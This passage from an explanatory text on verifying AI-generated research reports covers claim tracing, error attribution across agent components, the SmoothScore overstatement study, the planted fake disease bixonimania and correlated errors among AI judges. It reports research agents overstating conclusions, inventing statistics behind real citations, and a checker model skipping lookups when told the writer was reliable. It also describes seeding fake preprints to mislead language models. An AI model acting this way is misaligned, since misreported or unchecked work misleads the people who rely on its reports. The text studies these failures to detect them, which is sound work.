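| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 60.4% | 29.9% | 43.3% | 75.3% |
| AlignScore | 61.5% | 26.8% | 55.1% | 37.6% |
| INFUSE | 82.3% | 17.0% | 100.0% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, full text | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% |
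| GPT-4.1 Mini, full text | 17.7% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 60.7% |

INFUSE caught every unsupported news claim because it flagged almost everything. VeriTrail with *q* at 1 had a balanced accuracy of 84.6% on the books and 83.0% on the news, compared with 76.5% and 74.0% for retrieval. The full-text models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle long documents better.

Small differences between the scores mean little, because the human verdicts are uncertain. Agreement among the annotators of the news claims was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the researchers, rather than the majority, decided the final label for 19% of these claims.

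For every 100 unsupported claims in the news collection, VeriTrail catches about 90 with *q* = 1 and raises 73 false alarms. With *q* = 3, it catches about 56 and raises 10. A higher *q* gives VeriTrail more chances to find evidence it overlooked, which reduces false alarms, but also gives the model more chances to accept an unsupported claim.

If a person will read every flagged claim and a missed error could do serious harm, *q* = 1 is better. If a program deletes flagged claims automatically, or nobody has time to check many false alarms, *q* = 3 is better. Raising *q* further may not help, since on a subset of the news claims, going from 3 to 5 reduced the share caught from 50.0% to 45.5% and didn't improve precision.

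VeriTrail scores well partly because of tracing, but much of its advantage comes from the model's careful selection of evidence. When the researchers replaced the model's choice of evidence sentences with a search for similar text, the tracing method did worse than ordinary retrieval on the books, though it still did better on the news. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim has support could use the model's evidence selection without the intermediate texts.

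### What it costs

On the news collection, each question's graph contained about 114,000 texts on average. VeriTrail examined about 0.3% of them per claim when *q* was 1 and 1% when *q* was 3, because it follows only the inputs that might matter and often stops early.

With GPT-4o, checking one news claim with VeriTrail cost $1.22 at *q* = 1 and $2.12 at *q* = 3, compared with 4 cents for retrieval. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash at *q* = 1 reduced the cost to 14 cents, and Metropolitansky and Larson report that VeriTrail still outperformed the other methods. At that price, checking a 200-claim report would cost $28.

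The reported cost of human annotation was $2.41 per news claim, more than VeriTrail cost even with GPT-4o. But that paid for four people to judge each claim, so one person's judgement cost about 60 cents. The annotators also had much less to search, because they were given only the nine or ten articles linked to each question. A person with the right documents can therefore cost less than VeriTrail with GPT-4o, but would need far longer to trace a claim through 114,000 texts.

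### Mistakes in the verdicts

Metropolitansky and Larson read 60 wrong verdicts from each collection. Unsupported claims mostly passed because the model either drew a conclusion that didn't follow or ignored part of the claim. In one case, it accepted that a character called Harry was Charlie's husband because she was eager to see him again, which is an invented link between two real characters. In another, it accepted that "NATO and its member states" had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the evidence covered only the member states.

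The model failed on supported claims for more varied reasons. One such claim was that Nike's unit sales of clothing had fallen in North America. The model found the right sentence but missed the heading "North America" several lines above it. Another claim was that three women's stories in a novel were connected, but the evidence was too scattered for one search to collect.

### Where errors arise

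For the claims that VeriTrail correctly flagged, Metropolitansky and Larson counted how often it named each stage. They averaged the results over 13 versions of the method for the books and 15 for the news:

| Process | Stage | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | Summaries of single passages | 20% |
| Book summaries | Summaries of those summaries | 47% |
| Book summaries | Final summary | 32% |
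| GraphRAG | Entities and relationships | 15% |
| GraphRAG | Combined descriptions | 9% |
| GraphRAG | Summaries of groups of entities | 41% |
| GraphRAG | Partial answers | 13% |
| GraphRAG | Final answer | 22% |

In both processes, errors most often came from an intermediate step where the model combined several texts, as when it merged the two Reyes. Combining texts isn't always so risky, since GraphRAG's combined descriptions had the lowest share of errors. GraphRAG writes its group summaries once and uses them for every question, so an error in one summary can spread to several answers. In this test, all 20 answers drew on the same set of summaries.

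The evidence for these shares is thin. Each version contributed only 24 book claims or 32 news claims on average, and many of these were probably the same across versions. The researchers found that different versions named similar stages, but they didn't have people check whether those stages were correct, so an error common to all the versions could have gone unnoticed.

### Which component of a research system is at fault

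Hirsch and colleagues trace unsupported statements and citation errors to the components of their three deep research systems. In each system, a searcher retrieves and condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator directs the work and produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which writes the first draft.

The method starts with a sentence in the final report that lacks adequate citations. A model searches the texts the orchestrator received for passages that support the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the orchestrator has hallucinated. If they do, the model checks for three citation errors: relying on a passage that had no citation, giving no citation at all, and leaving out a citation that the sentence needs.

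If the orchestrator made none of these errors, the program repeats the test on the component that wrote the supporting passages. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

The researchers also sampled sentences from each component directly, whether or not they ended up in the final report. The two measures give very different pictures:

| System | Component | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of final-report errors |
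|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

The orchestrator was most at fault in all three systems, although in AI-Q and MS-Agent it made fewer errors per sentence than the researcher. One reason for this difference is that the final report doesn't use everything the other components write.

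The method probably raises the orchestrator's share of the errors because it works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator alone and doesn't count the invention. This could happen often, since 70.8% of the AI-Q researcher's sampled sentences contained an error. Correcting the orchestrator's citations would then reveal the researcher's earlier errors. When Hirsch and colleagues told the AI-Q orchestrator not to use uncited information, its share of the remaining errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%.

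Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. The rest were citation errors. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues think this is due more to the small model it runs on than to the system's design, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

An invented claim can acquire citations to real articles as it passes from one component to the next. In one trace, AI-Q's searcher summarised several pages about a new office of the US Space Force and added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases, which none of the pages stated. The researcher repeated this and attached the addresses of two of the pages. The orchestrator then wrote of "plans to integrate tracking data" and cited three real articles. The researcher and the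 orchestrator had both accurately reported what they received, so comparing the report with the researcher's notes would not have revealed the error.

Components that summarised one document at a time had the lowest error rates. MS-Agent's single-page summaries had errors in 0.9% of sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries, which cover several pages at once. The three systems also run on different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

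Replacing the researcher's notes with extracts from single pages raised AI-Q's citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the instruction about uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so these gains could be partly due to chance.

The traces are also uncertain. On a sample of sentences from AI-Q, the program chose the same supporting passages as human annotators 75% of the time. A trace through several components depends on several such choices, so a person should read its passages before changing a system because of that trace.

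The same approach can work on a conversation. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an invented detail to the earlier message that led to it, such as a request that the user later corrected. Tracing sources back over several steps scored 40 to 50 points higher on F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) than looking for them in one step.

### When the intermediate texts are hidden

All these methods need the intermediate texts. If a provider shows only the finished report and its sources, a reader can still compare each claim with the sources and reject any claim they don't support. In the Norwell case, that would be enough to reject both C5 and C7.

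But the graph would then contain only the records and the memo, so a trace would attribute every unsupported claim to the memo. That happens to be right for C7 but would be wrong for C5. The analyst might correct the memo without learning that the merged note on Reyes had the same error, and would have no way to find other reports that had used the note.

A missing source document causes a similar problem at the other end of the graph. Hirsch and colleagues didn't judge TrajectoryKit's search results because they didn't have the source pages, so they could not have traced an error back to its origin if it began in one of those results.

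Asking the system how it arrived at a claim doesn't replace the missing texts, because the model writes its explanation afterwards. That explanation may be post-rationalised, like a citation added to a finished answer. Even with every text on file, a reviewer can't trace what happened within a single step. If a model reads all 120 records and writes the memo in one go, no intermediate text shows where it merged the two Reyes into one.

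An analyst who controls the process can run each stage as a separate request and save each output with an identifier and a list of its inputs. These records have to be saved while the system is running. Metropolitansky and Larson had to generate new summaries of the 22 books because an earlier study had not kept all the intermediate texts. New summaries were good enough for a new experiment, but rerunning the process can't explain an error in an existing report, because the second run may produce different notes and mistakes.

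## Testing conclusions drawn from many records

A report can pass every check of its individual claims and still reach the wrong conclusion. Its writer may have left out a record that contradicts the conclusion, applied a finding about one depot to a whole firm, or relied on a false premise. No single record shows a conflict of interest at Norwell Freight, so a checker can't settle C8, the memo's conclusion, by comparing it with a single source.

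### Writing out the claims that a conclusion needs

The test starts with a list of the claims that must hold for the conclusion to follow. For each one, the checker asks what would happen to the conclusion if the claim were wrong, or weaker than the report makes it. C8 needs C1 to C5:

| Claim | What the records support | Effect on C8 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, Calder has a controlling share of Norwell | All of it | None |
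| C2, Reyes controls Calder | D. Reyes is Calder's director | Small, because a director can have a conflict of interest too |
| C3, Reyes works in city procurement | All of it | None |
| C4, she approved three Norwell contracts | She signed two | Small, because one contract would be enough |
| C5, the two Reyes are one person | Their birth years differ | C8 no longer follows |

Two of the five claims go beyond their records, but this does little to weaken C8. The failure of C5 is enough on its own to make the verdict on C8 "not supported". C8 could still be true, because the two people named Reyes were born 23 years apart and could be parent and child, which might well be a conflict of interest. However, no record mentions a family connection.

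C6 and C7, the claims about the payment, are not on the list. Removing Orrin Consulting, the memo's most obvious invention, does not change C8, so a checker who corrected only that error would have left the accusation against Dana Reyes in the memo.

The evidence against C5, the birth year in R22, was in the file from the start, but the memo doesn't mention it. Following citations won't uncover an omission like this, because citations lead only to records the writer chose. The checker has to work out what the file would contain if the claim were false, and look for that. If the two Reyes were different people, the file might contain two dates of birth, two home addresses or two staff numbers, so the search should cover every record containing the name Reyes.

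Omissions are harder to find when an AI system produces the evidence itself. A system that runs experiments can try many times and report the best result. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without the traces, a reader can't tell how many attempts failed.

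### How SmoothScore measures overstatement

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measure how often AI research reports draw conclusions that are stronger than their sources. They call this smoothing. A smoothed claim draws on several pieces of evidence, and some of them support at least part of it, but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. Their program, SmoothScore, works in five steps:

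1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, as complete passages. It has to keep every hedge and condition. A conclusion that lost the words "in some cases" at this stage would look overstated through no fault of the report.
2. Two agents compare each conclusion with each document that the report cites. The support agent copies out passages that back the conclusion. The skeptic agent copies out passages that contradict or limit it, and separately labels those that only confirm a limitation the conclusion already mentions.
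3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that each document covers, such as cost or accuracy, and merges these lists into one.
4. The model files each passage under an aspect according to its topic, whichever agent found it.
5. A judging model reads the conclusion with the sorted passages and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

One document often contains evidence both for and against a conclusion, so it makes sense to search twice. In the paper's example, a report favoured one way of building image generators over another. The support agent found a paper in which people rated pictures from one image model, Emu3, above those from a rival, SDXL. The skeptic agent found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on a different test. A check that looked only for support could have stopped at the human ratings and missed the table.

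The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, while keeping the general direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge's instructions forbid it to decide by counting passages, which is sensible because the skeptic agent will usually find something to cite against a conclusion. For example, the agents collected 61 passages supporting the conclusion that a certain training method would become a mainstream part of building reasoning models, and 77 opposing it. Many of the 77 described where the method works less well or which alternatives exist, but a method can become mainstream despite having weaknesses and alternatives.

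### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. They had picked questions that are open-ended and require combining many documents, so simpler questions would probably produce less smoothing. In this table, each range runs from a system's best dataset to its worst:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
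|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

In every combination of system and dataset, at least 22% of the conclusions needed more than an added caveat. Gemini Deep Research also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents. Across the seven systems, citing more documents tended to go with more smoothing. There was almost no such link within any one system, so telling a system to cite fewer sources is unlikely to reduce smoothing.

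Some conclusions combined findings that no source had tested together. One report described three techniques that each reduce the computing resources a model needs in certain settings, and concluded that using all three "ensures" fast responses at the largest scale. Other conclusions left out the conditions of an experiment. A type of image model had done well with less computing power in particular comparisons, but the report presented this as a general advantage. Other conclusions were worded too strongly. One report stated that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem, while its sources said only that the problem was reduced.

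The wording of the question can encourage this. A system asked which of two approaches is more promising has to choose one, and it tends to drop the qualifications that make the choice look less clear. Asking "Does Reyes have a conflict of interest?" may have the same effect. Asking which records point towards a conflict and which point away from one lets the system include R22 in its answer.

Another likely cause is that the systems hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited on the largest dataset, and worked from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters for the rest. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The limits of a finding are often stated deep in a document, where neither system would have seen them.

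Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving both models the full text of the documents they had cited, with or without instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more changed as follows:

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
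| Both | 12% | 25% |

Anyone who commissions a report can arrange both. Even then, one in eight of Luna's conclusions and one in four of Sonnet 5's needed a substantial correction.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions themselves, without knowing which system had written each one. They chose the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judging model, GPT-5, matched the first researcher 56% of the time and came within one point 93% of the time. It therefore agrees with a person about as well as a second person does. (The paper gives two different pairs of values for one of its agreement statistics, but both pairs lead to this conclusion.)

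When GPT-5 gave a score of 3 or more, the threshold that matters most, the first researcher did so too in only 62% of cases. If that held for every system and GPT-5 missed no such cases, the lowest rate in the study would drop from 23% to 14%. The differences between systems may also be smaller than GPT-5's scores suggest. Gemini Deep Research averaged 0.75 points more than Luna on the first researcher's scores, but 1.33 points more on GPT-5's. Luna and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, but favouritism seems unlikely to explain the larger gap, because a judging model from Google put it at 1.50 points. All the judges ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order.

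The scores themselves depend a good deal on the choice of judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same score as the first researcher only 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 19%, and both were much stricter. Scores from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

The study included no reports by people, so it can't show whether a human researcher would smooth less. Singha Roy and colleagues cite some evidence from Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise. But writing a long report that combines many sources is a different task from summarising a text.

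SmoothScore also searches only the documents that a report cites. If the Norwell memo had cited every relevant record except R22, the program could not have found the birth year 1961. Even if the memo had cited R22, the program might have missed the problem, because each agent reads one document at a time and R22 contradicts the memo only when read alongside R37. The judge would see the problem only if the agents had copied out both birth years. A person checking a conclusion should compare the records about each key entity side by side.

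A vague conclusion can also score well. The judge's score doesn't measure whether a conclusion is useful or covers everything important, so "the evidence raises questions about Norwell" might well get a 1.

### A disease that never existed

SmoothScore treats the cited documents as reliable, just as the benchmark LLM-AggreFact does. Neither would object to a careful, well-hedged report on bixonimania.

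Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a skin condition called bixonimania to show how information gets into language models. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. In 2024 she mentioned the condition in blog posts, then posted two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) under the name of an invented researcher at an invented university. When she described the symptoms to chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they eventually suggested bixonimania.

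The preprint *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) lists three authors who don't exist. Its abstract reads like that of a real trial, with 50 participants, a control group, and twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. A report that cited it for a link between bixonimania and blue light would pass the usual checks, because the preprint was on a real server, its title would match the reference, and its text supports the claim.

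Reading the whole paper would have shown that it was fake. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the methods section stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab. A system that reads only a few hundred characters of each source could miss both. Someone who knows some physics could also spot an error in the abstract, which gives the wavelength of the blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, the range from green to red.

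People missed the clues as well. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, cited the invented research. A peer-reviewed journal published the study in November 2024 and retracted it in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew the preprint in April 2026, 23 months after posting it. Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal article made the disease look more credible to language models. This is plausible, but she describes no test that separates the article's effect from that of the blogs and preprints.

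A single planted case can't show how often this happens. Singha Roy and colleagues mention a more systematic study by Pengyu Zhu and others, who found that one misleading document can lead a research system to a false conclusion.

### Counting origins instead of pages

By the end of 2024, blog posts, two preprints and a journal article had mentioned bixonimania. All of them went back to one team in Gothenburg, though someone looking it up could have taken them for separate sources.

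Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose that a source of a certain kind reports an event 80% of the time if it happened and 10% of the time if it didn't. One such report multiplies the odds that the event happened by 80 ÷ 10, or 8. In general,

odds afterwards = odds before × 8ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of independent reports. If the event had a 10% chance of being real to begin with, one report raises this to 47%, and three independent reports raise it to 98%. If two of the three merely copied the first, *k* is still 1 and the probability stays at 47%.

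A checker finds *k* by following each source's references back to whoever saw the event or made the measurement. Identical wording and shared mistakes are signs of copying. Two documents can also have the same origin without either citing the other. For example, the West Midlands letter and notes that reported 2,000 Dutch officers in Amsterdam both drew on one meeting. The ledger's source description is a good place to record the origin, so that three pointers to it aren't counted as three confirmations.

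### Invented references that later papers repeat

Fabricated references can spread without anyone planting them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some titles had no match even before people used language models, because of garbled text or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the rise above that earlier level as invented. They estimate that the four collections they examined gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued through December.

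Peer review removed few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there. Google Scholar also listed a growing number of works that other papers had already cited but that the researchers couldn't link to any real publication.

An invented reference can appear in several papers in at least two ways. An author may copy it from an earlier paper without opening the cited work, or several authors may use similar models that invent the same title. The Google Scholar entries don't show which happened, and either way the later papers don't confirm that the work exists. An entry in a scholarly index therefore counts as "found" only if it leads to the document.

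The study's own method is vulnerable to this problem. It accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference with that many citations would have passed. This is one reason to think the estimate is too low.

### What Directive 203 asks of a judgement

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets rules for American intelligence agencies when their conclusions rest on many uncertain records. It came out of reforms that followed the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The directive applies to people, but most of its requirements would also suit an AI-written report.

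The description of source quality mentioned earlier can cover how a source could know something, what motive or bias it may have, whether the information is out of date, and whether somebody may be trying to deceive the analyst. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most to the main judgements. Such a summary for bixonimania would have shown that everything depended on two unreviewed preprints.

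The directive also requires analysts to state how likely a judgement is and to explain why they are uncertain. They choose from fixed terms, each with its own range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is distinct from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that agencies have struggled with confidence levels because the 2007 directive called for them without defining them.

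Analysts must keep information from sources separate from their own assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. C5 is such an assumption, but the memo never states it. Analysts should also assess plausible alternative explanations and acknowledge significant evidence against their view. In the Norwell case, either requirement was reason enough to mention the two birth years.

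McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, explains what an AI tool would need to do to meet two of these standards, on separating evidence from judgement and on considering alternatives. It would have to cite and quote its sources and report facts without wording that interprets them. In his example, a surveillance team sees a suspected spy run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the observation with a conclusion. The tool would also have to show why each alternative explanation is less convincing than the main one.

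McMahon recommends an experiment to find out whether AI tools can do this but reports no results. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks how anyone could verify that a language model complies, but does not answer the question. There seems to be no published test in which raters scored AI-written analysis against the directive.

Such a test would need reliable ratings, which are hard to get even for human work. According to *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (2019), two raters agree on an assessment of each product, then a third person checks it. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that optimism about the directive assumes, among other things, that different raters apply the standards consistently and that high scores correlate with good reasoning. An AI system could learn to produce the right headings and paragraphs on assumptions and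 alternatives without having looked for either in the records.

Applied to the Norwell file, the directive's standards lead to a very different memo. The analyst has to choose a term for the chance that the two Reyes are one person. "Unlikely" is defensible, because it allows for a typing error in one of the records and for the coincidence that a company's director shares a name with the official who signed its contracts. The memo might read:

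> The records do not show a conflict of interest. Calder Holdings owns 60% of Norwell Freight (R14), and Calder's director is D. Reyes, born 1961 (R22). Dana Reyes, born 1984, works in city procurement (R37) and signed two Norwell contracts in 2023 (R38, R39). They are probably different people. This assumes both birth years are correct, which could be tested by finding each person's full date of birth in another source. They could be related, which might be a conflict of interest, but the file contains no evidence either way.

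## Deciding how much to check, and what human checkers miss

A person can check the revised Norwell memo in a few minutes, because it is based on five records. A report with 200 claims takes much longer. Whoever commissions the check can have someone check every claim against its records, or check only a random sample or the claims the decision depends on.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that a share *p* of a system's claims are bad. A randomly chosen claim is then good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen claims are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the limit:

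*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Claims read without finding an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single error among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%. The formula also holds only if the reader recognises every bad claim. If the reader catches only 60% of them, which is plausible given the unaided specialists' results in *DeepFact*, finding none in a sample of 60 shows only that the error rate is below 8.1%.

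Checking a random sample reveals little about any particular claim, even if the checker makes no mistakes. A sample of 60 claims from a 200-claim report has a 70% chance of missing any given false claim. If the report contained eight false claims, the sample would miss all of them about 5.4% of the time, so a clean result doesn't quite rule out eight false claims.

Sampling is a good way to measure a system if the claims come from many of its reports, because sixty claims from one report may all depend on the same few notes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the formula to work out when a system no longer needs checking. In one example, an undetected error takes ten hours to fix, and checking is worthwhile until fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show that the rate is that low, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The result covers only the kind of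 task in the sample, and a new version of the model would need a new sample.

### Starting with the claims that decide the matter

A decision requires checking the claims it rests on. The Norwell memo's conclusion, C8, rests on C1 to C5. C5, the claim that the two Reyes are one person, should come first because it is decisive and checking it takes only a comparison of two birth years.

A random sample of three of the memo's eight claims would leave out C5 five times out of eight. A sample of the memo's sentences would always leave it out, because no sentence states it.

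In a longer report, the checker can rank claims by how likely they are to be wrong and how much the conclusion would change if they were, relative to the time each check takes. The ranking depends on the decision the report is used for. If city auditors were deciding whether to trace Norwell's payments, they would check C6 and C7 first and wouldn't need to check the birth years.

The weakness of this approach is that people choose claims according to what they already expect. An officer who expected trouble from the Maccabi fans, as in the West Midlands case, might not have thought their previous match worth looking up. It is therefore sensible to keep some checks for a random sample. Someone with time for 60 checks on a 200-claim report could check 15 decisive claims and 45 random ones from the rest. If the 45 are clean, the limit for the rest of the report is 6.4%, compared with 4.9% if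 all 60 checks had been random and clean. That small increase is worth accepting to have every decisive claim checked.

### When a check is worth the time

A check is worth making if

*q* × *r* × *c* > *v*,

where *q* is the chance that the claim is bad, *r* is the share of bad claims that the check catches, *c* is the time lost later if an error escapes, and *v* is the time the check takes. Suppose that 5% of claims are bad and a three-minute check catches 80% of them. The check pays if an escaped error costs more than 3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8), or 75 minutes. A wrong depot address may cost less than that. A false accusation against a named official costs far more, and mostly to her.

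Claims about the time that AI saves often leave out *c*. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but produced 0.245 more wrong answers, so they saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes.

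Checking also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo takes figures from GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI models with human experts on professional tasks, in which an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Even if a model produced a perfect draft instantly, an expert who reviewed every draft would work at most 3.7 times as fast. Experts spent those 109 minutes grading, and they might take more or less time to review work they had to answer for.

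### Which results can go through without a person

Programs are cheap enough to run on every claim, but only some of their results settle anything. One way to divide the work is:

| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
| An identifier or quotation doesn't match the file | The program sends the claim back |
| The identifier and quotation match | The program accepts that the source exists, and a checker then judges support |
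| The checker finds full support, and the decision doesn't depend on the claim | The program accepts the claim, and a person rereads a random sample of such claims |
| The checker flags the claim or can't decide | A person reads the record |
| Two names may belong to one person or company | A person compares the identifiers |
| The decision depends on the claim | A person reads the record, whatever the checker's verdict |

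The random sample in the third row is necessary because a checker passes some bad claims, and nobody would otherwise see them.

A language model used as a checker should not be told how reliable the writer is. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each containing nine figures that it could look up in company filings. In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the model looked up figures in all 40 drafts and no error got through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

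Warning the model to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing. Lijo tested only one model, and the instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, so the model was partly acting on those penalties. The result is still a reason to leave the writer's reputation out of the instructions, though it isn't direct evidence about people.

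### Why models make the same mistakes

Asking a second model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the share was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

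After the researchers allowed for accuracy, pairs of models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Models with the same architecture also shared more errors. A second model from the same family is therefore a particularly weak check on the first. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so choosing a checker from another developer, as suggested earlier, removes only part of the problem.

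Two 2026 papers express the overlap as a number of independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have led to fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both always fail on the same items. For *k* judges,

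effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)φ],

which gives about 2.2 votes for the nine judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict from all ten counted for no more than that. Shared errors persisted across model families and styles of prompt.

Voting can't fix errors that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote can't pick out a correct answer that only one model gives.

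For two checkers that each miss a share *m* of bad claims, the share that both miss is

*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*).

In the earlier example of two checkers that each miss 20%, a φ of 0.39 raises the share that both miss from 4% to about 10%. The two most similar judges in the nine-judge panel had a φ of 0.60, which would raise it to almost 14%. These correlations come from other tasks, so they are only a rough guide to checking reports. On these figures, a second model still catches some of what the first one misses, but a check against a company register or by a person reading the record is more likely to fail on different claims from the first model.

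### Whether people open the sources

A person adds an independent check only by looking at the source, and in experiments most people don't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, and recorded how often the students hovered the mouse over a reference or clicked on it. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The sample was very small, but larger experiments suggest the same.

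Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five per answer. The study counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over its number to see the web address, which reveals little about whether the page supports the answer. Even so, participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%).

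*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants each answered eight questions with an AI system's help. The AI's answers to four of the questions included links to sources. Of the participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked on one for all four questions. Overall, people clicked in 26% of the cases where they could have. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people described their thoughts aloud as they used ChatGPT, and they clicked in 64% of such cases. Thinking aloud may have made them more careful, although the two studies differed in other ways too.

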